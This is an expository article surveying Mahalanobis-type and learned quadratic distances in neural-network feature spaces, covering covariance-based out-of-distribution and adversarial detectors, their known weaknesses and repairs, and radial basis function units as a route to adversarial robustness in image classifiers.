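# Learned Mahalanobis-type distances in neural network feature spaces for adversarial robustness

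## What is a Mahalanobis-type distance, and what has it to do with adversarial perturbations?

A Mahalanobis-type distance measures how far apart two points are while giving some directions more weight than others. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the original version in 1936, prompted by the need to compare skulls by their measurements, which differ in scale and tend to rise and fall together. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same idea to measurements that a neural network computes. Some hope this will make networks harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause an error.

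Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them and passes on a new list. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The numbers in between are called features. If a layer outputs 512 features, each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional feature space, and training tends to cluster images of the same class there.

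Most classifiers end with a layer that computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. A classifier can instead place a centre in feature space for each class, usually the mean of that class's training examples, and assign a new input to the class with the nearest centre. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) classify images this way using large pretrained networks that they do not retrain for the task. They compute the centres in one pass over the labelled images. Which centre is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance treats each cluster as a sphere, but Bolluyt and Comaniciu point out that a Mahalanobis distance can also accommodate clusters that are longer in some directions than in others.

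### The quadratic form

Write z for the feature vector of an input and c for a centre. The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. A Mahalanobis-type distance puts a matrix M in the middle:

D(z, c) = (z − c)ᵀ M (z − c)

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and M has one row and one column per feature. D is a sum over all pairs of features i and j. Each term is the entry of M for that pair times the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. A diagonal entry therefore sets how much a departure from the centre in one feature alone adds to D. An off-diagonal entry adds a cross term, whose sign depends on whether the two features depart from the centre in the same direction or in opposite directions. If M is the identity matrix, the cross terms vanish and D is the squared Euclidean distance. *Positive Semidefinite Metric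 Learning Using Boosting-like Algorithms* (2011) notes that a diagonal M only weights individual features, and that a full matrix is more general.

M has to be positive semi-definite, meaning that it is symmetric and that vᵀMv is at least zero for every vector v. Without the second condition, some squared distances would be negative. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) notes that when M is positive semi-definite, the square root of D is symmetric, is zero from a point to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. Two different points can still be at distance zero from each other. If M gives some direction a weight of zero, moving a point any amount along that direction does not change its distance from the centre.

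Mahalanobis set M to the inverse of a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the features, and the other entries are the covariances, which measure how pairs of features vary together. With a single feature, the formula becomes (z − c)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations between the point and the centre. The inverse covariance extends this to many correlated features. One can estimate Σ from the features of a trained network, or train M together with the network's parameters.

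The term "Mahalanobis distance" is used loosely. As is common in their field, Bellet and colleagues apply it to the quadratic form with any positive semi-definite M, which they admit is "an abuse of terminology". It is clearer to keep "Mahalanobis distance" for the form with the inverse covariance, to call the form with a trained matrix a learned quadratic distance, and to use "Mahalanobis-type" for both. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) notes that the name is also widely used for both the distance and its square. The square is easier to compute with and ranks the centres by nearness in the same order.

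Any positive semi-definite M factorises as M = L Lᵀ for some matrix L. Substituting this into the formula gives

D(z, c) = (z − c)ᵀ L Lᵀ (z − c) = ‖Lᵀ(z − c)‖²

where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. So a Mahalanobis-type distance is a Euclidean distance after a linear map: apply Lᵀ to every point, then use a ruler. (Bellet and colleagues write M = LᵀL, which is the same thing with L transposed.) When M is the inverse covariance the map is a whitening transform, after which the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The factorisation also has a practical use. Whatever numbers L contains, L Lᵀ is positive semi-definite, so a training procedure that adjusts L can never produce an invalid distance. And an L with fewer columns than there are features projects the points into a smaller space, which makes distances cheaper to compute.

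The points at a given Mahalanobis-type distance from a centre form an ellipsoid, whereas the points at a given Euclidean distance form a sphere. If M gives a direction zero weight, the ellipsoid extends to infinity in that direction. When M is the inverse covariance of the data, the ellipsoid at distance 1 extends one standard deviation from the centre along each of its axes, so it is longest where the data vary most. A diagonal M can only stretch the ellipsoid along the feature axes, and off-diagonal entries are needed to tilt it.

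### Two points at the same Euclidean distance

Take a class with two features, its centre at the origin and the covariance matrix

Σ = [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]]

The first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 1.6 / (2 × 1) = 0.8, so when one is above its mean the other usually is too. The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) both have a squared Euclidean length of 2² + 1² = 5. A diagonal matrix built from the two variances also gives both points the same value, 4/4 + 1/1 = 2.

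The full inverse can. The determinant of Σ is 4 × 1 − 1.6² = 1.44, and so

Σ⁻¹ = (1/1.44) × [[1, −1.6], [−1.6, 4]]

For (2, 1) the squared Mahalanobis length is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/1.44 = 1.11. For (2, −1) it is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/1.44 = 10. The lengths differ only because the cross term changes sign. If the class follows a normal distribution, about 57% of its members lie further out than (2, 1) by this measure, but fewer than 1% lie further out than (2, −1), so only the second point is very unusual for the class.

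The linear map shows why. One valid choice of L sends a point (a, b) to ((a − 1.6b)/1.2, b), where 1.6b is the best linear guess of the first feature from the second and 1.2 is the standard deviation of the guess's error. For (2, 1), the guess is 1.6 and the error is a third of a standard deviation, so the point lands at (1/3, 1), with squared length 1.11. For (2, −1), the guess is −1.6 and the error is three standard deviations, so the point lands at (3, −1), with squared length 10.

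The ellipse of points at distance 1 from the centre has half-axes of about 2.17 and 0.55. A step of length 1 from the centre along the short axis therefore produces about fifteen times as much squared distance as a step of the same length along the long axis.

### Adversarial perturbations

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies adversarial perturbations as evasion attacks, which alter an input at the time of use without affecting training. Typically, a person still sees the original class in the altered image, but the model predicts another. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong class. If the classifier decides by distance, a targeted attack tries to move the input closer to the chosen class than to any other. For example, *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026)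 describes a system that authenticates devices by Mahalanobis distance, and the targeted attack on it searches for a small change that brings one device's reading closest to another device.

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a way to measure it and a limit on its size, conventionally written ε. An L-infinity limit caps the change in each input value at ε. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it over many. The usual limits for images are fairly settled. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The attacks on these models have an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 on the larger images of ImageNet, or an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a limit of 8/255 lets each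 value move by up to eight steps. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the details of any defence. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the predicted labels or scores, or build a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same inputs also fool the target. Limiting attackers to black-box access gives little protection, since NIST reports that recent black-box attacks succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

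White-box attacks on neural networks mostly use gradients. Training computes how the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, changes with each of the network's parameters. An attacker computes how the loss changes with each input value and moves the input in the direction that raises it. A one-step attack does this once, moving the input by the full amount allowed. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the input back if it exceeds the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard example. Iterative attacks usually find more errors, because the gradient at the starting point describes the loss accurately only near that point.

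Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Researchers usually report it next to clean accuracy, the share correct on unaltered inputs. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the minimal adversarial perturbation of an input as the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. A successful attack proves that this minimum is no larger than the change it found, but a failed attack proves nothing, because a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack of that size, and a weak attack makes the measurement too high. When researchers adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks, the scores of many models that had looked reliable fell significantly, according to *Geometry Is Not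 Robustness* (2026). One common cause of inflated scores is gradient masking, in which a model lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018), even though the examples exist.

### Why the choice of distance might matter

Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that a learned Mahalanobis-type distance may make a network more robust to adversarial perturbations. They object that Euclidean distance treats all attributes as equally relevant, whereas a quadratic distance can account for how much each one varies and how they correlate. If the network learns the matrix of this distance during training, the classes may separate well enough that a small perturbation no longer moves a point across the boundary between them.

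To illustrate the possible gain, we can extend the two-feature example by calling the class at the origin A and adding a class B, centred at (2, −1) with the same covariance. The table gives the smallest change in feature space, measured by Euclidean length, that would move each of three points from A to B.

| Point in class A | Nearest centre by Euclidean distance | Nearest centre by Mahalanobis distance |
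|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| (2, 1) | already assigned to B | 0.89 |

Under Euclidean distance, ordinary variation within class A uses up the margin, and a typical member ends up on the wrong side of the boundary without any attack. The Mahalanobis boundary runs parallel to the line through these three points, so moving along that line brings a point no closer to the boundary. The top row favours Euclidean distance instead, because with two centres and one shared matrix, the Euclidean boundary is the one furthest from both centres, and no reweighting can increase the margin there. A learned distance can help only with points away from their class centre, and only if it correctly distinguishes directions of ordinary variation within a class from directions that separate the classes.

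An attacker will look for the directions to which the matrix gives most weight, because a small step in those directions changes the distances most. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods of learning a distance for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which aim at clean accuracy, can produce distances that are less robust than Euclidean distance. In a neural network, the limit ε applies to the input while the matrix acts on the features, and the layers in between may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

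The idea therefore depends on both the matrix and the network. A small perturbation may be less able to move a point to another class if the matrix gives weight only to variation that bears on the class, and if the network does not turn small input changes into large movements in the heavily weighted directions.

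## What does a covariance matrix estimated after training capture, and what does it miss?

The simplest way to obtain a matrix is to train a network as usual and then measure how its features vary. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach to detect adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. For example, a picture of a house number is OOD for a network trained only to tell animals and vehicles apart. The detector warns that a prediction may be unreliable but does not correct it.

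### The detector step by step

Lee and colleagues start with a trained classifier and leave its parameters unchanged. The classifier ends in a softmax layer, which adds a constant to each class's weighted sum of features and converts the results into probabilities.

1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature vector z of each.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class c to get its centre μ_c.
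3. Subtract from every feature vector the centre of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. This is a tied covariance, which all classes share.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D(z, μ_c) to every centre, using Σ⁻¹ as the matrix, and keep the smallest.
5. Do the same at several layers of the network, and add up the results with a weight for each layer.
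6. Flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes keeps the number of values to estimate manageable. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from a class with fewer images than features has no inverse.

Lee and colleagues set the layer weights by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on examples of normal and abnormal inputs. Before the final measurement, they also compute how the distance to the nearest centre changes with each pixel, then move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that shortens the distance. This tends to widen the gap between normal and OOD images.

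These additions account for much of the detector's performance. In one test, Lee and colleagues ran the detector on a ResNet (a common type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs and the threshold set so that 95% of normal images passed. The plain distance at the last feature layer flagged 54.5% of the house numbers. The nudge alone raised this to 92.3%, the extra layers alone to 91.5%, and the two together to 96.4%.

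The argument for using this distance rests on a property of normal distributions. Suppose that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution around the class centre, with the same covariance for every class. Expanding the distance gives

D(z, μ_c) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term does not involve the class, so it cancels in any comparison between classes. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a softmax layer computes. Gaussian classes with a tied covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax network might follow such distributions. They support this by reporting that assigning each image to the nearest centre by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the original softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset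 with 100 classes) and SVHN.

However, the converse does not hold. If we multiply every class density by the same function of z, the features stop being Gaussian, but the ideal softmax layer changes at most in its constants. A softmax layer that classifies well therefore gives no information about the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which the detector needs to recognise an input far from every class.

### Detection results in 2018 and 2026

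Lee and colleagues tested the full detector on four attacks. FGSM changes the image in one step, BIM does so over several, and DeepFool and CW search for a very small change that causes an error. All four are designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. The table shows results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%. LID, the strongest earlier detector, uses the distances to neighbouring points to estimate how many dimensions the data fill locally.

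| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 96.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 88.5 | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| CW | 82.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |

When Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector on each attack, it had the best AUROC in 23 of 24 cases across two networks, three datasets and four attacks. These were strong results for 2018, but a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still miss many of the inputs it is meant to catch. In the house-number test, the plain distance missed almost half of the OOD images despite an AUROC of 93.9%. In the introduction to the 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues describe the 95.8% for CW as the share of attacks caught when 95% of normal images pass. That would be a much stronger result, but their results table lists the figure as an AUROC.

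The detector's performance also depends on the examples used to tune it. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it flagged 91.9% of house-number images after tuning on house numbers, but only 41.9% after tuning on FGSM images. Someone who deploys such a detector usually does not know which abnormal inputs it will receive.

Recent comparisons are less favourable. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested 17 OOD detectors that work on already trained networks. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. The plain Mahalanobis distance had a mean false-positive rate of 62.9% on ImageNet, in the middle of the field, and 90.7% on CIFAR-100, the worst of all. Their baseline uses only one layer, so it lacks one of the additions that had helped so much in 2018.

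Bolluyt and Comaniciu show the effect of the matrix itself more clearly, because they compare Mahalanobis distance directly with Euclidean distance on three large pretrained networks. Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons, and in the remaining one both distances were perfect. With OpenAI's CLIP network and CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the false-positive rate on similar-looking OOD images was 64.2% for Euclidean distance and 35.5% for Mahalanobis. An estimated covariance captures something useful about the features, but how much it helps varies greatly between networks.

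Detectors of this kind weaken once the attacker knows of them. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector, as routinely bypassed by adaptive attackers. Newer detectors look for other signs of an attack. Kaul and colleagues compare an image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after rounding the pixel values to prime numbers. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add random noise to medical scans and measure how much the prediction changes. In tests with four standard attacks, their method flagged on average 94.8% of attacked scans and 3.0% of clean ones.

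### Features are not Gaussian, and classes differ in spread

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the plain Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs well with some networks and badly with others. On NINCO, a collection of OOD images whose creators removed anything belonging to an ImageNet class, the false-positive rate was 58.2% with one transformer, a SwinV2, and 31.3% with another, a ViT. The SwinV2 was more accurate on ImageNet (87.1% against 84.5%). Müller and Hein attribute the difference in detection to how well the features fit the assumption of Gaussian classes with a tied covariance.

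One check of the Gaussian assumption uses the lengths, or norms, of the feature vectors. In many dimensions, vectors from a Gaussian distribution all have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, almost every vector has a length between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussian distributions they had fitted to the SwinV2, and their lengths varied little. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied far more, both within classes and between them. The real features were also far from their class centres more often than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. The ViT's features came close to fitting the assumption.

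Müller and Hein also measure how well the tied covariance fits individual classes. If all classes had the same covariance, whitening with the shared matrix would give each class variance 1 in every direction. They compute the squared difference between a class's whitened variance and 1 in a random direction, then average over directions and classes. This deviation score was 0.26 for the SwinV2 and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots of these scores give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared value, about 51% for the SwinV2 and 22% for the ViT.

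When classes differ this much, the shared ellipsoid is too tight for broad classes, so their normal members trigger false alarms, and too loose for compact ones, so an OOD input near them can go undetected. With SwinV2 and a threshold set to reject 5% of normal ImageNet images, the false alarms came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. A good fit would spread them over nearly all classes.

Giving each class its own covariance matrix would remove the assumption that all classes share one, but the matrices would be hard to estimate. ImageNet has somewhat over a thousand training images per class, and the SwinV2 has 1,024 features, so many of these matrices would be nearly singular.

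### The length of the feature vector distorts the score

Müller and Hein also found that SwinV2 images with long feature vectors tended to get large distances, and those with short ones small distances, whether or not the images were OOD. The formula explains part of this. Keep the direction u of a feature vector fixed and change only its length s, so that z = su. The distance to a centre is then

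D = s² uᵀΣ⁻¹u − 2s μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹u + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

For long vectors the first term dominates, and the squared distance grows with the square of the length. As s shrinks to zero, the squared distance approaches μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, whatever the image shows. For an ordinary training image, the squared distance to its own centre equals, on average, the number of features. If some centre's squared distance from the origin is about that number or less, an image that barely activates the network will pass as normal.

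In practice, the plain distance can accept images as normal that any person would reject. Müller and Hein tested it on 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour ones, and counted a failure whenever more than 10% of a set passed as normal. It failed on 10 of the 17 sets with a SwinV2 and on 14 with a CLIP-trained ViT.

Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distances. After this normalisation, neither network failed on any of the 17 sets. The SwinV2's deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and its false-positive rate on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the ViT's without normalisation. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the mean false-positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The largest drop was for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, from 95.5% to 44.5%.

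Normalising made results worse for three of the 44 networks. One was the ViT with the well-behaved features, whose mean rate rose from 25.7% to 28.3%, and another was a larger ViT trained with the same recipe. Their feature lengths already fitted the Gaussian assumption, so normalising had little to correct, and it discards any information in the lengths.

All of this evidence concerns OOD inputs. Unlike adversarial examples, the NINCO images were not chosen to fool a particular network. The poor Gaussian fit is a property of the network's features, so it is a concern for any use of the estimated matrix. The improvement from normalisation may not carry over to attacks, because an attacker can still change the direction of the feature vector, and the normalised distance ignores any change that affects only its length.

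### Small variances get large weights

Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes, its principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. Let λ_i be the variance along axis i, and let y_i be the displacement of a point from the centre along that axis. Then the Mahalanobis distance is

D = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

A displacement of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the distance along an axis with standard deviation 1, but 100 along an axis with standard deviation 0.01. Each axis contributes exactly 1 when averaged over the training data, however little variance it has. With 512 features, the nine axes with the most variance therefore contribute less than 2% of the average distance.

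Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, showed that the detector relies heavily on the axes of small variance. They considered the tied covariance implausible, even though the detector worked well. A softmax layer compares features mainly by their angle, so the classes tend to spread outwards from the origin in different directions and cannot all have the same covariance.

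To find out why, they split the 512 axes of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the greatest variance and the remaining 503. They then measured how well each group could classify CIFAR-10 images and distinguish them from images of house numbers.

| Axes used | Classification accuracy | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| The 9 of greatest variance | 94.1% | 88.1% |
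| The other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |

The nine axes contain everything needed to classify the images, yet they are worse at detection than Euclidean distance, which scored 89.3%. The other 503 are nearly useless for classification, where guessing would give 10%, but they detect house numbers as well as the full set does. (The axes in the two columns differ slightly, because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class centres only for the detection test. When they repeated the detection test with the 503 axes from the classification test, the AUROC was 93.9%.)

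A further variant replaced all the classes with a single Gaussian distribution and measured the distance from the overall mean. This score uses no class labels, and it also had an AUROC of 93.9%. The detector thus works mainly by flagging features in regions where the features of normal images almost never fall. The success of the 2018 method does not show that its model of the classes is right.

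Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the comparison on adversarial images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and detectors tuned on each attack, the single Gaussian scored 95.8% AUROC on CW and 91.0% on DeepFool, compared with 95.9% and 91.4% for the original method. Class information mattered more in some other cases, such as a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where removing it lowered the DeepFool score from 85.3% to 73.5%. They also observed that FGSM images vary more than normal images along the axes of small variance, so an attack on the classifier disturbs features that the classifier hardly uses. An attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid that disturbance.

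Large weights on small variances also make the matrix unstable. If the true variance along an axis is 0.0001 and the estimate is half that, the axis counts twice as much as it should. The same absolute error on an axis with variance 1 makes no noticeable difference. Bolluyt and Comaniciu expect the problem to be worse when a large pretrained network is applied to a new task, because the new images may use only part of the feature space, leaving some variances so close to zero that inversion magnifies noise.

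Rank reduction repairs the covariance matrix by dropping the axes of smallest variance before inverting it. It keeps enough axes to account for 99% of the total variance, or 95% if the variances fall off slowly. Because this rule is fixed, it needs no tuning on validation data. Rank reduction gave a higher AUROC than both the plain Mahalanobis and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, although the gains over the plain version were often small. With OpenAI's CLIP network and CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate on similar-looking out-of-distribution images fell from 35.5% to 34.5%. With the MetaCLIP2 network and ImageNet, the rate on less similar out-of-distribution images fell from 36.7% to 29.6%.

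This result may be compatible with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the useful signal is in the axes of small variance, although the two appear to conflict. Kamoi and Kobayashi removed the top nine axes and kept everything below, whereas Bolluyt and Comaniciu removed only the last 1% to 5% of the variance. Both results would make sense if the signal is mostly in the axes of intermediate variance and the axes with the very smallest variance are mostly noise. The networks also differ, since the ResNet had learned the task and the CLIP networks had not.

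Rank reduction is a bigger drawback when defending against attacks than when detecting OOD images. The dropped axes have zero weight, so an attacker who knows which ones are missing can move features along them without changing the distance.

### The matrix describes the data, not the decision

The covariance measures how much features vary among clean images. It does not measure how far an attacker can move each feature by changing a few pixels. When these two quantities differ greatly, using the inverse covariance can improve accuracy on clean images but reduce robustness.

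The example of classes A and B in the previous section illustrates this. Their centres were (0, 0) and (2, −1), and the smallest change in feature space that moved a point from the centre of A into B had length 0.89. Suppose there is also a third feature, uncorrelated with the first two, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0 in class A and 0.1 in class B.

For a tied covariance, the boundary between the classes is perpendicular to the vector Σ⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A). Adding the third feature changes this vector from (2.5, −5) to (2.5, −5, 10), so the third feature gets the largest weight even though the two centres barely differ in it. If the features are Gaussian and the classes equally common, clean accuracy improves from 94.3% to 95.1%. But the smallest change that moves the centre of A across the boundary shrinks from 0.89 to 0.48.

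No other matrix would classify clean points from these distributions better than the estimated one. The smaller margin matters only if small pixel changes can move the third feature far enough to cross it. Lee and colleagues' procedure cannot check this because it never measures how a small change to a training image affects its features.

The same calculation shows how a detector and a classifier with the same matrix can depend on different features. Suppose instead that the third feature has mean 0 in both classes. An input with a value of 1 for that feature is ten standard deviations from the mean, which adds 100 to its squared distance from both centres. The detector will almost certainly flag it, but the predicted class does not change because the two increases cancel. A high weight can therefore make a detector more sensitive without making the classification more robust.

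The estimated centres and covariance can also go out of date, because further training changes the features they describe. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles every feature. Re-estimating the centres and covariance would give exactly the same distances as before. With the old estimates, an image whose features used to equal its class centre μ_c would now be at a squared distance of μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c from that centre, and might trigger an alarm.

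Re-estimating the matrix takes one pass over the training images, which is a minor inconvenience if the network rarely changes. But if the distance is used during training, the features change at every step, and the need to re-estimate becomes a real obstacle. This is one reason to train the matrix together with the network.

### The case for leaving the matrix fixed

Estimating the covariance matrix after training has practical advantages over learning it. The network needs no retraining, so the method works on models that are too expensive to retrain or whose training data are not public. The network's accuracy on ordinary images doesn't change as long as the original softmax layer still makes the predictions. The centres and covariance have closed-form formulas, and the only setting to choose in the plain version is the threshold. Bolluyt and Comaniciu stored the centres and the matrix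 in 2 to 6 MB per dataset, which lets one network serve many tasks.

Adding a class also takes little computation. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's centre and fold its covariance into the shared matrix, without changing the network. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then added the other half one at a time. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. The Mahalanobis classifier reached 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained for each new class. They also found that OOD detection still worked well when the network had few training images or some of the labels were random.

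Several of the faults are simple to fix. Normalisation and rank reduction each add only a few lines of code. Müller and Hein also tested a version that subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes. It lowered the mean false-positive rate only slightly, from 42.5% for the plain distance to 41.8%, and normalisation brought it down to 38.9%.

Kim and Yoon observed that a normal image tends to be close to one class centre and far from the rest, whereas an OOD image is at more similar distances from all of them. As a repair, they add the variance of the distances across classes to the normalised score, which lowered the mean false-positive rate on ImageNet from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance is nearly useless when used alone, with a false-positive rate of 88.9%, and its weight in the combined score has to be tuned. The gain was smallest for a ViT with fewer features than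 classes, where the centres cannot all be equally far apart.

This variant illustrates why success on OOD images may not transfer to attacks. A targeted attack that moves an image close to one wrong centre and leaves it far from all the others reproduces the pattern that Kim and Yoon associate with normal images. Their score would then make the attacked image look more normal.

The repairs raise the standard for any method that trains the matrix. An improvement over the plain distance of 2018 is weak evidence for training the matrix if dividing the features by their length would have achieved the same thing with almost no extra computation. But none of the repairs can change the features themselves, so they cannot make a network less sensitive to small changes in the input pixels.

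## How can the matrix be trained together with the network?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues learn the matrix by gradient descent, along with the network's other parameters. They reject an estimated covariance because the features keep changing during training, and they add that even an exact covariance would not be optimised for the model's accuracy.

Their main aim, though, is robustness. They believe ordinary networks are too linear, and they combine the learned distance with units that respond only near a centre.

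### Linear units and radial basis function units

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. A linear unit computes wᵀx, a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who may change each input by up to ε can increase this sum the most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The sum then grows by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a 784-pixel image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and weights that average 0.1 in absolute value, each pixel adds 0.025 on average and all 784 add 19.6. A deep network is not linear as a whole, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its designers choose nearly linear units because they are easier to train.

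The output of a radial basis function (RBF) unit depends only on the distance between its input and a centre. The usual form is exp(−βD), where D is the squared distance and β sets how fast the output falls as D grows. The output is 1 at the centre and close to 0 far away, whereas the output of a linear unit keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two types on MNIST, using a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. The attack fooled a shallow softmax classifier on 99.9% of images, and the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 79.3%. A shallow RBF network made errors on 55.4% of images. Its average confidence was 1.2% in those errors and 60.6% on clean images. When tested on random noise, the softmax classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 59.8% of the images, while the RBF network never did.

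"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, but only in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. The RBF network was still wrong on more than half of the attacked images, and its low confidence helps only if the user can do without an answer.

A shallow RBF network also generalises poorly, because moving a digit a few pixels sideways can take the image far from the centre. A deep network could first compute features that change less under such shifts. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several such models, including deep RBF networks, but every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attacks had a high error even on its training data.

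De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, attributes the difficulty to the exponential being almost flat far from the centre. The gradient there is near zero, so a centre that starts in the wrong place barely moves. High dimensions make this worse. With 512 uncorrelated features of variance 1, a typical point has a squared distance of about 512 from the mean. If β is 1, the response is about 10⁻²²², which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Setting β to 1/512 at the start gives a response of 0.37 and a usable gradient.

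De Alfaro's remedy was to train with a false derivative that decays more slowly than the true one. With plain gradient descent, his networks of RBF-type units reached at most about 85% accuracy on MNIST. With the false derivatives, a network with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units reached 97.0%, compared with 96.9% for a network of sigmoid units and 98.6% for one of ReLU units. So the RBF-type units could represent a good classifier, but plain gradient descent failed to find it.

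The flatness that obstructs training is also part of the case for robustness. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that a small perturbation affects the response less as the input gets further from the centre. The response is flat at the centre and changes fastest at a distance of 1/√(2β), so this is true only beyond that distance. Flatness can also hinder gradient-based attacks, as it hinders training, so any robustness measured on RBF units could be partly due to gradient masking.

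Goodfellow and colleagues wrote their RBF unit with a matrix in the exponent, but most RBF layers use Euclidean distance, which weights all features equally. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a layer with trained centres and widths and notes that its distance function "is almost always chosen to be Euclidean".

### The radial basis mapping block

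Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues add a block of RBF units with a learned matrix to the layers of a convolutional network. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions, each with a vector of K features that describes one region of the image.

1. Take the feature vector z at each position of the grid.
2. Compute its squared distance to each of P learned centres c_k, using D(z, c_k) = (z − c_k)ᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (z − c_k). The matrix Ψ takes the place of the covariance. It is the product AAᵀ, and training adjusts the entries of A.
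3. Turn each distance into a response φ_k = exp(−β_k D(z, c_k)), with a learned width parameter β_k for each centre.
4. Add up the responses with learned weights, plus a constant.
5. Append the result to the original features at that position, and pass both on.
6. After the last layer, apply a softmax and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.
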